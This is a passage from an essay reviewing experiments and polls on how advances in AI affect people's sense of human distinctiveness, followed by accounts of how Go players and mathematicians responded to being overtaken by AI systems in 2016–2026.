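Experiments with later AI produced a different pattern. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a 2025 paper in BMC Psychology, reports three experiments with 920 participants in China. They concern agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, which psychologists distinguish from experience, the capacity to feel. In one experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots still had very little, and 80 read nothing. They all then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for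 humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about limited robots.

The researchers attribute this to distinctiveness threat, the unease people feel when something outside their group seems to share what made the group special. People can respond by deciding that something else makes their group special. In an experiment with 350 people, those who read about capable robots agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 4.09 in the other group). This belief statistically accounted for part of the change in their ratings of agency. Their ratings of experience were nearly the same as the other group's.

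However, the scale makes it hard to say what changed. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan has reason to move planning towards the robots' end, even if they still think it matters just as much in human life. The researchers designed a last experiment, with 330 people, to show that the threat itself causes the change. But one group read that robots have agency similar to humans' and the other read that they don't, so the texts changed people's beliefs about robots as well as how threatened they felt. The effect was also small. The experiments are better evidence that people came to see agency as less exclusively human than that they came to value it less.

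### Watching a robot dance

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that a machine can also change how people see each other. In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Everyone read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, rating it 3.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.81 among those who saw it do parkour.

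Participants then considered three proposals that an employer might make. Factory workers would get meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, sleep in tiny capsule rooms, or wear wristbands that tracked their every movement. Support was low in both groups, but it was higher among those who had seen the robot dance, averaging 3.04 out of 7 against 2.64. (The difference for the wristbands was small enough to be due to chance.)

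Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people judge one thing to be more like another they have just thought about. A dancing robot seems a bit like a person but still seems to have much less of a mind. If people put it in the same category as humans, it lowers their view of the whole category. The opposite process is contrast, in which people treat an example too extreme to fit the category as a standard and judge everything else to be unlike it. In an earlier study that Kim and McGill cite, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan.

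To test this, they showed the same videos to 451 people and told half of them that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal images. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much descriptions such as lacking depth or lacking self-restraint applied to people in general. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means participants saw people as less human.

| Video | Robot with ordinary abilities | Robot with extreme vision |
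|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Watching the robot dance made people in general seem less human when it had ordinary abilities, but the effect reversed when it had extreme vision. These differences are only a third of a point, but Kim and McGill registered their studies in advance, and the pattern held after they controlled for how threatened participants felt. In a further study, a machine with purely cognitive skills did not have the same dehumanising effect. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes another study, in which people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff.

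The robot experiment does not show that a superintelligence would make people seem more human to one another. X-ray vision is not superior intelligence, and in a separate test the robot's extra powers did not lead people to credit it with more of a mind. The effect of a contrast also depends on which trait people are comparing. A cold superintelligence could make people seem warm and also make them seem stupid, just as Jordan made people feel unathletic.

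### Meeting a chatbot

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked participants to rate their own capacities to act and to feel, and how uniquely human they thought these capacities were. After seeing responses from a language model, participants rated their own capacities more highly than before but thought them less uniquely human.

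Someone can consistently believe both. A woman who hears her neighbour singing learns that she isn't the only singer in the street, but she may also notice how good her own voice is. This bears on the argument that people who base human worth on being unique will have to fear each new machine, because these participants gave up some of their claim to uniqueness without thinking less of their own minds.

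This is only one result, though, and a before-and-after comparison does not rule out that people may have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. A few responses from a chatbot are also very different from years of relying on one. Reactions probably vary from person to person too. Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, describes other experiments in which lonelier people attributed more feeling to language models, though this depended on how much they had encountered such models before.

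### Does a more intelligent machine seem more moral?

People who are losing to machines at intelligence might still comfort themselves that they are better in other ways. The orthogonality thesis gives this belief some support, because it implies that a more intelligent machine need not be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 British participants, on whether ordinary people share that view.

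A pilot study with 331 people comes closest of these experiments to testing a story about superintelligence. One group read that experts expected AI to become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human", perhaps soon. The other read that AI could never be intelligent in the way people are. The first group rated how moral AI would be in the near future at an average of 3.20 out of 7, and the second at 2.57, a difference of about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.48). The first group also trusted AI more and thought it considerably more dangerous.

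Another pilot, with 374 people, found a larger difference in perceived morality (*d* = 0.63), but participants read about a single system that either had or hadn't identified a promising vaccine, not about whether AI in general would overtake humanity. They may have thought the successful system was good because it had done something good.

The main studies avoided this problem by describing intelligence in general terms, and compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In a study of 695 people, those who read that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent expected that character to be more moral. In another study, 739 people read that a breakthrough had suddenly given Tom or OmegaAI superhuman intelligence, and ratings of morality rose more for the AI than for the man.

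A more intelligent machine might know more about morality without being more motivated to act on it. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral knowledge and the motivation to help others and avoid harm. Ratings of both rose with intelligence. In a study of 362 people, increasing intelligence raised OmegaAI's perceived moral motivation by about twice as much as Tom's (*d* = 1.07 against 0.56). In the final study, 365 people said explicitly that they expected greater intelligence to cause these changes. They also expected it to make an AI more trustworthy and more dangerous.

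These answers are about machines, so they don't show how the participants saw themselves. But people who think intelligence brings goodness could find it harder to believe that they are worth protecting from a more intelligent successor. Even the pilot study participants who read that AI would far surpass human intelligence, though, rated it as less moral than the average person, at −1.16 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who read that AI would never match people rated it lower, at −1.65, so the prospect of superintelligence narrowed the perceived moral gap.

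### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human, while the Chinese experiments asked whether it was more essential to humans or to robots. People could truthfully answer that thinking is as essential to humans as ever and that it is now essential to robots too. Kim and McGill asked about people in general, while Jacobs and his colleagues also asked participants about their own minds. Answers to these questions can differ because someone may think less of humanity without thinking less of themselves.

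The studies also made different comparisons. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* points out that people have long expected machines to have some of Santoro and Monin's shared attributes, such as doing computations and detecting sounds. News about AI would probably not change anyone's mind about those. Santoro and Monin also compared readers who were thinking about AI with readers who weren't, whereas everyone in the second Chinese experiment read about robots, whether capable or not. If thinking about any robot makes people stress human feelings, both groups would have done so, which could explain why their ratings of experience hardly differed.

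How a machine is presented may affect whether people contrast themselves with it or assimilate to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people watched a short video describing language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion version believed more strongly that the models could do things such as have intentions and remember. The result held with another 604 people. If Kim and McGill are right, a machine that seems to have more of a mind is also more likely to lower people's opinion of one another. An article about a program that wins at Go gives readers much less reason to see the program as similar to themselves.

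Using AI could also affect people differently from reading about it. Someone who reads that AI has mastered law may imagine it is flawless, while a lawyer who uses it all day also sees its mistakes. Or she may find that it does in a minute what used to take her all afternoon, which could trouble her more than reading about AI would. The experiments can't separate these possibilities because participants had only brief contact with AI during them.

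AI has also changed since some of the studies. Santoro and Monin counted "having relationships" as distinctively human. By May 2026, 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with language models, according to the overview accompanying *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Many of them may still think only humans have real relationships, but a researcher who repeated Santoro and Monin's study today would have to ask people again which attributes they think AI lacks.

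### What the public and the experts expect

Opinion polls reach a wider range of people than most of these experiments, but they usually ask about humanity's future rather than how people see themselves. In July 2025, the Elon centre asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect 12 human capacities by 2035. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Poll* (2025) reports that people expected more harm than good in all 12. About six months earlier, the centre had asked 301 technology experts the same questions, and their answers are in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025). The table shows the percentages expecting mostly negative or mostly positive change in six of the capacities.

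| Capacity | Public: negative | Public: positive | Experts: negative | Experts: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55 | 9 | 50 | 14 |
| Thinking deeply | 53 | 14 | 50 | 21 |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 49 | 8 | 45 | 12 |
| Ability to act independently | 49 | 11 | 44 | 29 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43 | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42 | 9 | 39 | 18 |

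The public and the experts were about equally gloomy on most of these, but the experts were more hopeful about creativity, curiosity and solving problems. The centre had chosen which experts to invite, so their percentages don't represent experts in general. In a 2024 Pew survey, by contrast, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the following two decades, compared with 17 per cent of the public, according to The Next Web (2026). That question was broader, and people who build AI may well see it differently from people who study its effects on society.

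In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 41 per cent of the public expected AI to change "the essence of being human" for better and worse in equal measure, 25 per cent mostly for the worse and 9 per cent mostly for the better, while a fifth didn't know. More educated people tended to be more worried, although they are usually more positive about new technology. By 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans told the centre that AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking.

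But people are much more positive about AI in their own lives. In September 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues at the Pew Research Center reported that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent thought it would make them better. Yet in February 2026, 21 per cent said chatbots helped their own creativity and only 11 per cent said they hurt it, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The rest saw no difference, didn't use chatbots or didn't answer. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79 per cent of 1,025 Americans said AI had been a good influence on their lives overall.

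Pew asked about the future of AI in one survey and the present use of chatbots in the other, so the questions are not identical. People may also fail to notice a slow decline in their own abilities. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat worries about humanity as evidence that people have come to think less of themselves.

A few survey questions concern self-image more directly. In a January 2025 survey by the Elon centre, half of Americans who used language models said the models were smarter than they were, including 26 per cent who said "a lot smarter". The question didn't cover whether they minded. People seem more protective of their sense of purpose. *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026), Verasight's survey of 1,000 people in March 2026, found that only 22 per cent agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their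 own, while about 45 per cent disagreed.

In November 2021, Pew asked more than 10,000 Americans about brain implants that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Of these, 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. This suggests that most Americans had not adopted the transhumanist view of the mind as something to upgrade. The polling behind the *Statement on Superintelligence* covered what developers should be allowed to build, so it also doesn't show how the prospect of superintelligence makes people feel about themselves.

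### Testing the stories themselves

Most of these experiments test how people respond to news of AI's progress or to a particular machine, not to transhumanism or the singularity. A report that a program has won at Go describes an achievement. A story about the singularity also presents humanity as a stage on the way to something greater, and a transhumanist story presents a person's limits as faults to be fixed. Either story could change how readers see themselves even if the news alone did not, or it could have no further effect.

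Some research comes close to testing whether these ideas change how people see themselves. In a pilot study, Myers and Everett described AI that would surpass everyone, but asked people only about the AI. Hoes and Gilardi gave people headlines about extinction and asked about the risks. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review by Jo (2026), lists anxiety about the boundary between humans and machines and anxiety about catastrophe among the forms of distress that patients may bring to a doctor. Jo suggests that imagined scenarios, media stories and experts' warnings may strengthen the fear of catastrophe. But Jo treats AI anxiety as a form of stress rather than a diagnosis, and says there is limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms.

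A better test would start with one factual passage about the AI of 2026 and give it different endings. One group would read only the facts. A second would also read that people can use such technology to overcome their limits, a third that humanity is a stage in the growth of intelligence, and a fourth that human minds occupy a short stretch near the bottom of a long scale of intelligence. A fifth group would read an unrelated passage about trees. The endings should be equally hopeful, or each should come in a hopeful and a gloomy version. Otherwise, differences between the groups might only reflect the tone of the texts.

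Afterwards, participants would answer separate questions about themselves and about humanity. They could say how intelligent they feel, how much it bothers them to forget a name, whether they are content to grow old, and whether their life would be worth less if their memory failed. Researchers could also observe their behavior, for example by giving them a puzzle, mentioning that a machine solves it in a second, and seeing how long they carry on for fun. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, have already shown that this kind of effect can be measured. People in the United States and the Netherlands judged identical slogans for a health campaign, and found the task less meaningful if they believed an AI had written them.

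The study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. If a story shifted people's self-image by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, they would need about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across five groups. For a shift of 0.1, they would need about 8,000 in all. They would need even more people if they repeated the questions a month later to see whether any change lasted, because some participants would drop out.

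The results could support more than one side. If readers of the transhumanist story became less content with their memories and more hopeful about their future, both Huxley and his critics would be partly right. Contrast with a superintelligence might lead readers of that ending to rate their own intelligence lower and their friendships as more important. If all three stories had the same effect as the plain facts, writers concerned about the stories would have less reason to worry, at least about the effect of a single reading.

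People who have believed in a singularity for ten years may be different from people who read about it for five minutes. Comparing these long-term believers with everyone else would not show how the belief changed them, because someone who already hates growing old is more likely to become a transhumanist. Hacking's loop would also take years, since people have to start living by a description before they can change it. Researchers could instead ask the same few thousand people the same questions every year, and check whether those who adopted one of these ideas began to see themselves differently before adopting it or only after.

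## What being overtaken did to Go players and mathematicians

The people in the psychologists' experiments spent a few minutes reading about capable machines or watching them. Professional Go players have lived for ten years with programs that beat them, and over a few months in 2026 mathematicians saw machines solve some of their most famous problems. If being surpassed takes away an activity's worth, the Go players and mathematicians should have noticed.

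### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, and players had long thought that a master needed intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles. Lee expected to win easily but lost 4–1. The program's 37th move in the second game was so odd that commentators at first took it for a mistake. Lee later said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

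Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had learned Go as an art in which two people make something together, and he wondered how much of that was left. In 2024 he told the New York Times that after his defeat he could no longer enjoy the game.

Few people have said so plainly that a machine took the meaning out of their work, and Lee already had money and fame. But he had also been quarrelling with the Korean Go association since 2016, and he was past the age at which most players win world titles. Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, wept when he lost all three of his games to a stronger version of AlphaGo in 2017, but he went on to win more world titles. The chance to be the strongest human player seems to have been enough to keep him competing,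 even though he could no longer hope to be the strongest player of all.

In a 2023 paper in the scientific journal PNAS, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance the program's own choice would have given. If the program's choice gave 55 per cent and the player's gave 52, the player's move was three percentage points worse. By this measure, play hardly improved for 65 years and then got better soon after AlphaGo. Players also departed more often from sequences that earlier professionals had played, and these departures were increasingly associated with good moves.

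We cannot observe how play would have changed without AlphaGo, but a coincidence seems unlikely after so long without improvement. Some of the improvement probably comes from players memorising programs' openings. The study also measures only skill, so Lee could accept all its figures and still say that the game had lost its point.

Ten years after Lee's defeat, professionals still compete for titles and prize money, and prepare with programs. Korean fans nicknamed Shin Jin-seo, the leading player of the 2020s, "Shintelligence" because his moves so often match a machine's. Broadcasts show each side's chance of winning, so an amateur at home can spot a champion's mistake before the champion does. Organisers also have to stop players from using programs during matches, a rule that makes sense only if people value a person finding the move. In 2020 the Korean association suspended a 13-year-old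 professional for a year for using a program in an online match.

Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* describes chess as thriving, and the largest chess website passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025. A television drama and the pandemic probably helped more than computers did. Interest in Go has fallen in South Korea, where Myongji University decided in 2024 to close its department of Go studies, but the decline began before AlphaGo. A game can evidently stay popular after computers surpass its best players, and its popularity seems to depend mostly on other things.

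Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, expects his colleagues to carry on for the same reason that people still play chess. He gives this as one of his grounds for cautious optimism in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. The hope is reasonable, but chess players can start a new game after a program wins, while a theorem that a program has proved no longer needs proving. People also watch chess for the players, whereas much of the value of mathematics to people outside the field lies in its results.

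### From May to November

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of dots on an infinite sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. Days later Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told a tense audience at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that there was "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

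OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October the company released hundreds more results, some on questions that had been open for decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It had been open for 167 years. A month earlier Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

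Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed it was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. But no person had read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

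### What the mathematicians were mourning

After the October release Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said he had cried and woken his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. For *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) also spoke to Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who felt exhilarated on some days and disoriented on others, with "enormous grief". Both men have secure positions, so they were not grieving over money, though they may still have been mourning their standing. Thompson thinks bruised egos and lost status are part of the grief, along with something harder to dismiss.

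Buzzard took the word "grief" literally. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he sorts colleagues into the first four of the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages: denial, anger, bargaining and depression. Under depression he mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma, a small step on the way to a theorem. ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard himself wakes up excited every morning, even though he has been overtaken too. He had been leading a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic did it first.

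Buzzard's stages of grief call for some caution. He places the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI's output, under denial. One member, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, says he will never use AI. But a person can know exactly what a machine can do and still refuse to use it. And because the fifth stage is acceptance, the scheme can make a lasting objection look like a phase, much as Freud treated disbelief in psychoanalysis as hurt pride. Buzzard says that some of these people would deny they are grieving, and that he means no criticism of them.

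Three graduate students at MIT collected broader evidence of how common such feelings are than journalists' interviews with a few well-known people can provide. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions replied. They published the results on 29 October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The table combines figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

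| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in academic mathematics | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The answers are very lopsided, but people chose whether to take part, and those upset about AI had more reason to. Nobody asked chemists or historians the same questions for comparison. The survey also can't separate the fear of not finding a job from a loss of meaning, since nearly the same share reported each. About 17 per cent of respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind. It is hard to love the work when you are spending that much of a student stipend to keep up with colleagues who use AI.

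To separate the two losses, researchers would need to compare people who differ in only one of them, such as retired professors and postdoctoral researchers looking for work. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) asks mathematicians about their place in the profession and the economy for a similar reason, though Hagen says the survey isn't rigorous. Baker calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and understands why students and researchers without tenure are frightened.

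### If the worth is in being first

Mathematicians have traditionally given their highest honours to whoever proves a hard theorem first. Anyone who thinks the worth of the work lies in being first has lost a great deal, because machines now often find the proof sooner. The Go player Lee Sedol retired for a similar reason.

Tao spoke about this loss in an interview called "No More Heroes", a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said there had been something romantic about a "heroic age" in which Andrew Wiles could work alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. He expects an industrial era of large collaborations, in which new things become possible and others are lost. Physicists and biologists went through this change long ago, when some papers began to have thousands of authors. Physicists still found physics worthwhile, although their collaborators were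 still people.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would be glad to see mathematicians give up their "ownership culture", which gives whoever proves a theorem first a lasting claim to it. They compare it to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anybody can make gold, there is little point in fighting over it. For now, though, mathematicians whose livelihoods depend on credit can't easily stop wanting it, and the fight over it has become more bitter. Some of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey had stopped talking about unfinished work, in case a colleague fed the problem to a machine and published first.

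Others tried to protect credit with new rules. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which came out of a workshop in the Netherlands in June 2026, makes 23 recommendations. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to trace the ideas they rely on and to keep credit and responsibility with humans. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians signed it, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*.

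Keeping responsibility with humans is sensible, because a program can't answer for a mistake. Credit is more awkward, because a rule about authorship can't change who had which idea, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of their work on the Riemann hypothesis. The declaration also says that AI can hide the human labour behind a result, which matters to the people involved. Baker complains that much of the news about Navier–Stokes left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas were essential to the solution.

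### If the worth is in understanding

The most common response to AI's success in mathematics is that theorems were never the purpose of the field. People who hold this view usually quote William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Baker agrees that human understanding is the main reason to do mathematics. He does not base this on any special human talent, since he thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematician alive.

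In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that mathematical understanding requires more than solving as many problems as possible. The solutions also have to be correct, people have to be able to follow them, and other mathematicians have to digest and accept them. Finally, somebody has to work them into the textbooks, in the form that makes most sense rather than the one that came first. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting results. These goals used to go together, because a person who proved a hard theorem usually understood it and could teach it. A machine can now solve problems without meeting the other goals. Tao said in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people have worked out how "to automate outcomes without process".

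Tao also argues that a proof can be too well written. When a person finds a step hard, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader knows to slow down. An AI can remove these signs and leave a proof that is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such pages.

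Scholze gives an example of a result that brought no understanding. Researchers look for elliptic curves, a kind of equation, with high "rank", which roughly measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. Two mathematicians found one of rank 29 and explained it geometrically. The newer examples of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations, and "we didn't *learn* anything really", he said.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make understanding part of what "proof" means. They argue that for most of history people could grasp and share a proof, so anyone with enough training could check it without trusting anyone else. Nobody can do that with seventeen million lines of code. They are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, on better authority than a few referees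 could give, and everything that depended on it is settled too. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, few mathematicians have checked every result they use anyway.

Tao's version is easier to accept. He proposes that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct but incomplete in November 2026, and people still had plenty to do.

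### If the worth is in the company

Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes wrote that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and his voice broke as he said so. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu similarly describes research as joining a slow conversation among people over thousands of years. She fears that machines will now mostly talk to machines. She compares AI's mathematics to a new album from her favourite band that turned out to be AI-generated, and says she wouldn't buy it.

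Strogatz and Yu think a better theorem from a machine wouldn't make up for losing the conversation between mathematicians, just as a better letter from a stranger doesn't replace one from a friend. They could hold this view however capable machines become, but it raises the question of who got to take part in that conversation. Thompson points out that Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to solve for decades. Yu might reply that Jin took part in the result but not the conversation, though most people never had a chance to take part in either.

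Teaching also keeps the conversation going. Baker notes that universities employ many of their mathematicians because undergraduates take their classes, and he hopes that good teaching will now earn more respect. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that whatever purpose people see in mathematics, humans can achieve it only if they have the time and opportunity to study it. He objects to the idea that society should give its resources to whatever produces the most truth, whether that is a person or a model.

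Aougab adds that mathematics is "by definition" a human practice, but this is a weak argument. Even if medicine were defined as care that people give one another, patients would still want whatever cured them. His point about opportunity is better. A student who never struggles with an easy problem will not be able to follow a hard one, and Yu worries that AI is "burning the ladders" for the next generation, including her daughter.

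### If the worth is in play

*Math after AI* opens with the pleasure of staring at a blank sheet of paper and trying to grasp something abstract. Buzzard's student had presumably felt this pleasure too before ChatGPT proved the lemma. Other people seem to want to protect it. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) reports a survey of 31 people, most of whom preferred ways of working in which AI did not fully automate mathematics. The sample is tiny, and the respondents could have had other reasons, such as not trusting the output.

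The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that play of this kind was the best thing people could do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but they accept a rule that makes the task harder because they want the activity that the rule makes possible. The book's hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable who plays all summer and starves, argues that in a utopia where machines supply everything people want, games would be the only thing left to do.

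Suits included science in this. His character Seeker loves looking for the truth, but utopia's computers already hold every answer. Seeker can still choose not to look the answers up, as people do with a crossword whose solution is on the back page. A mathematician in 2026 could treat the Riemann hypothesis the same way and try to find a proof without reading Alpöge's.

The book ends with a troubling vision in which some people in utopia decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones computers make, and that scientific problems with known answers need solving again. Then they pass laws against the computers. Suits saw that people might reject a life of play even if nothing was wrong with it, and he wrote this nearly fifty years before anyone founded an association for human mathematics. The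 association's members have other worries, including what AI might do to the planet, so his vision doesn't show that they are deluded.

Nick Bostrom asks a harder version of the question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He points out that if machines did all the work, sufficiently advanced technology could also undermine the practical reasons for other things people might expect to keep them busy, such as staying fit, learning languages and bringing up children. A pill might replace the gym, a machine might put French straight into someone's brain, and a robot might be a more patient parent. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy", to distinguish it from merely having no job.

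He thinks a good deal would remain. People could feel pleasure, have rich experiences and become absorbed in things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as people do in games. They would also have goals that come from their ties to other people and to traditions, and they couldn't delegate some of these. If a woman has promised her grandfather that she will learn his favourite song and sing it at his birthday, a recording by a better singer won't keep the promise.

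### An answer or a retreat?

Cynics on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now they say the prizes were for understanding. The readers in Santoro and Monin's experiments also put more weight on what machines seemed to lack.

Buzzard replies that experts have known for decades that the best theorems bring new understanding. Thurston's essay is good evidence for this, since he wrote it long before mathematicians had to compete with language models. What mathematicians value has also changed before. Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs by solving equations in public duels, and people remember Euclid at least as much for organising other people's results as for his own. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires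 understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became the main measure of achievement because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale, which needn't mean that proof is what makes mathematics valuable. So understanding is an old goal, although mathematicians now give it more priority.

The reply is a retreat if it depends on machines being unable to explain, choose good definitions or build theories, because it will then hold only until they can. Andreas Thom, whose field OpenAI's models entered in August, said that the new concepts had emerged when people worked on the machine's result, so it was "not yet the AI that does it". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard found that the best models explained the easy parts of an argument at too much length and the hard parts too briefly. Tao thinks textbook-making is the stage of mathematical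 work that AI is least able to speed up.

By the end of November, machines were already doing much of this work. McBurnett describes three efforts that followed the Riemann proof. Anthropic's staff and Claude cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation of it. About ninety people and their coding agents found 293 false statements in a rival 940-page proof written entirely by a human. People directed all three efforts, but AI did much of the drafting and checking. *Math after AI* warns that anyone who hopes machines are inherently unable to write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to be "robustly superhuman" very soon at what mathematicians currently do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians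 are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

The reply is much stronger as a claim about what people want for themselves. A machine can explain a proof to a student, perhaps better than any professor, but it can't understand the proof in the student's place. If the goal is for people to understand, a machine that explains well helps them reach it. Put this way, the reply also avoids the mistake Vallor found in the word "superhuman", of treating a person as a list of tasks. Baker already uses AI to understand ideas that interest him, and says he would be thrilled with it if he could freeze this moment.

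Bostrom could still argue that if a machine could put the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into someone's head overnight, they would understand it without any of the effort, and most of what Tao gained from struggling with Bourgain's work would seem unnecessary. Some mathematicians would probably take the offer. Those who refused would have to say that they wanted to work it out themselves, which would make it a game in Suits's sense. That seems a perfectly good reason, and climbers don't feel that a helicopter has made the summit pointless. But it is a humbler reason than many mathematicians had before, when they believed that the rest of humanity was waiting for their results.

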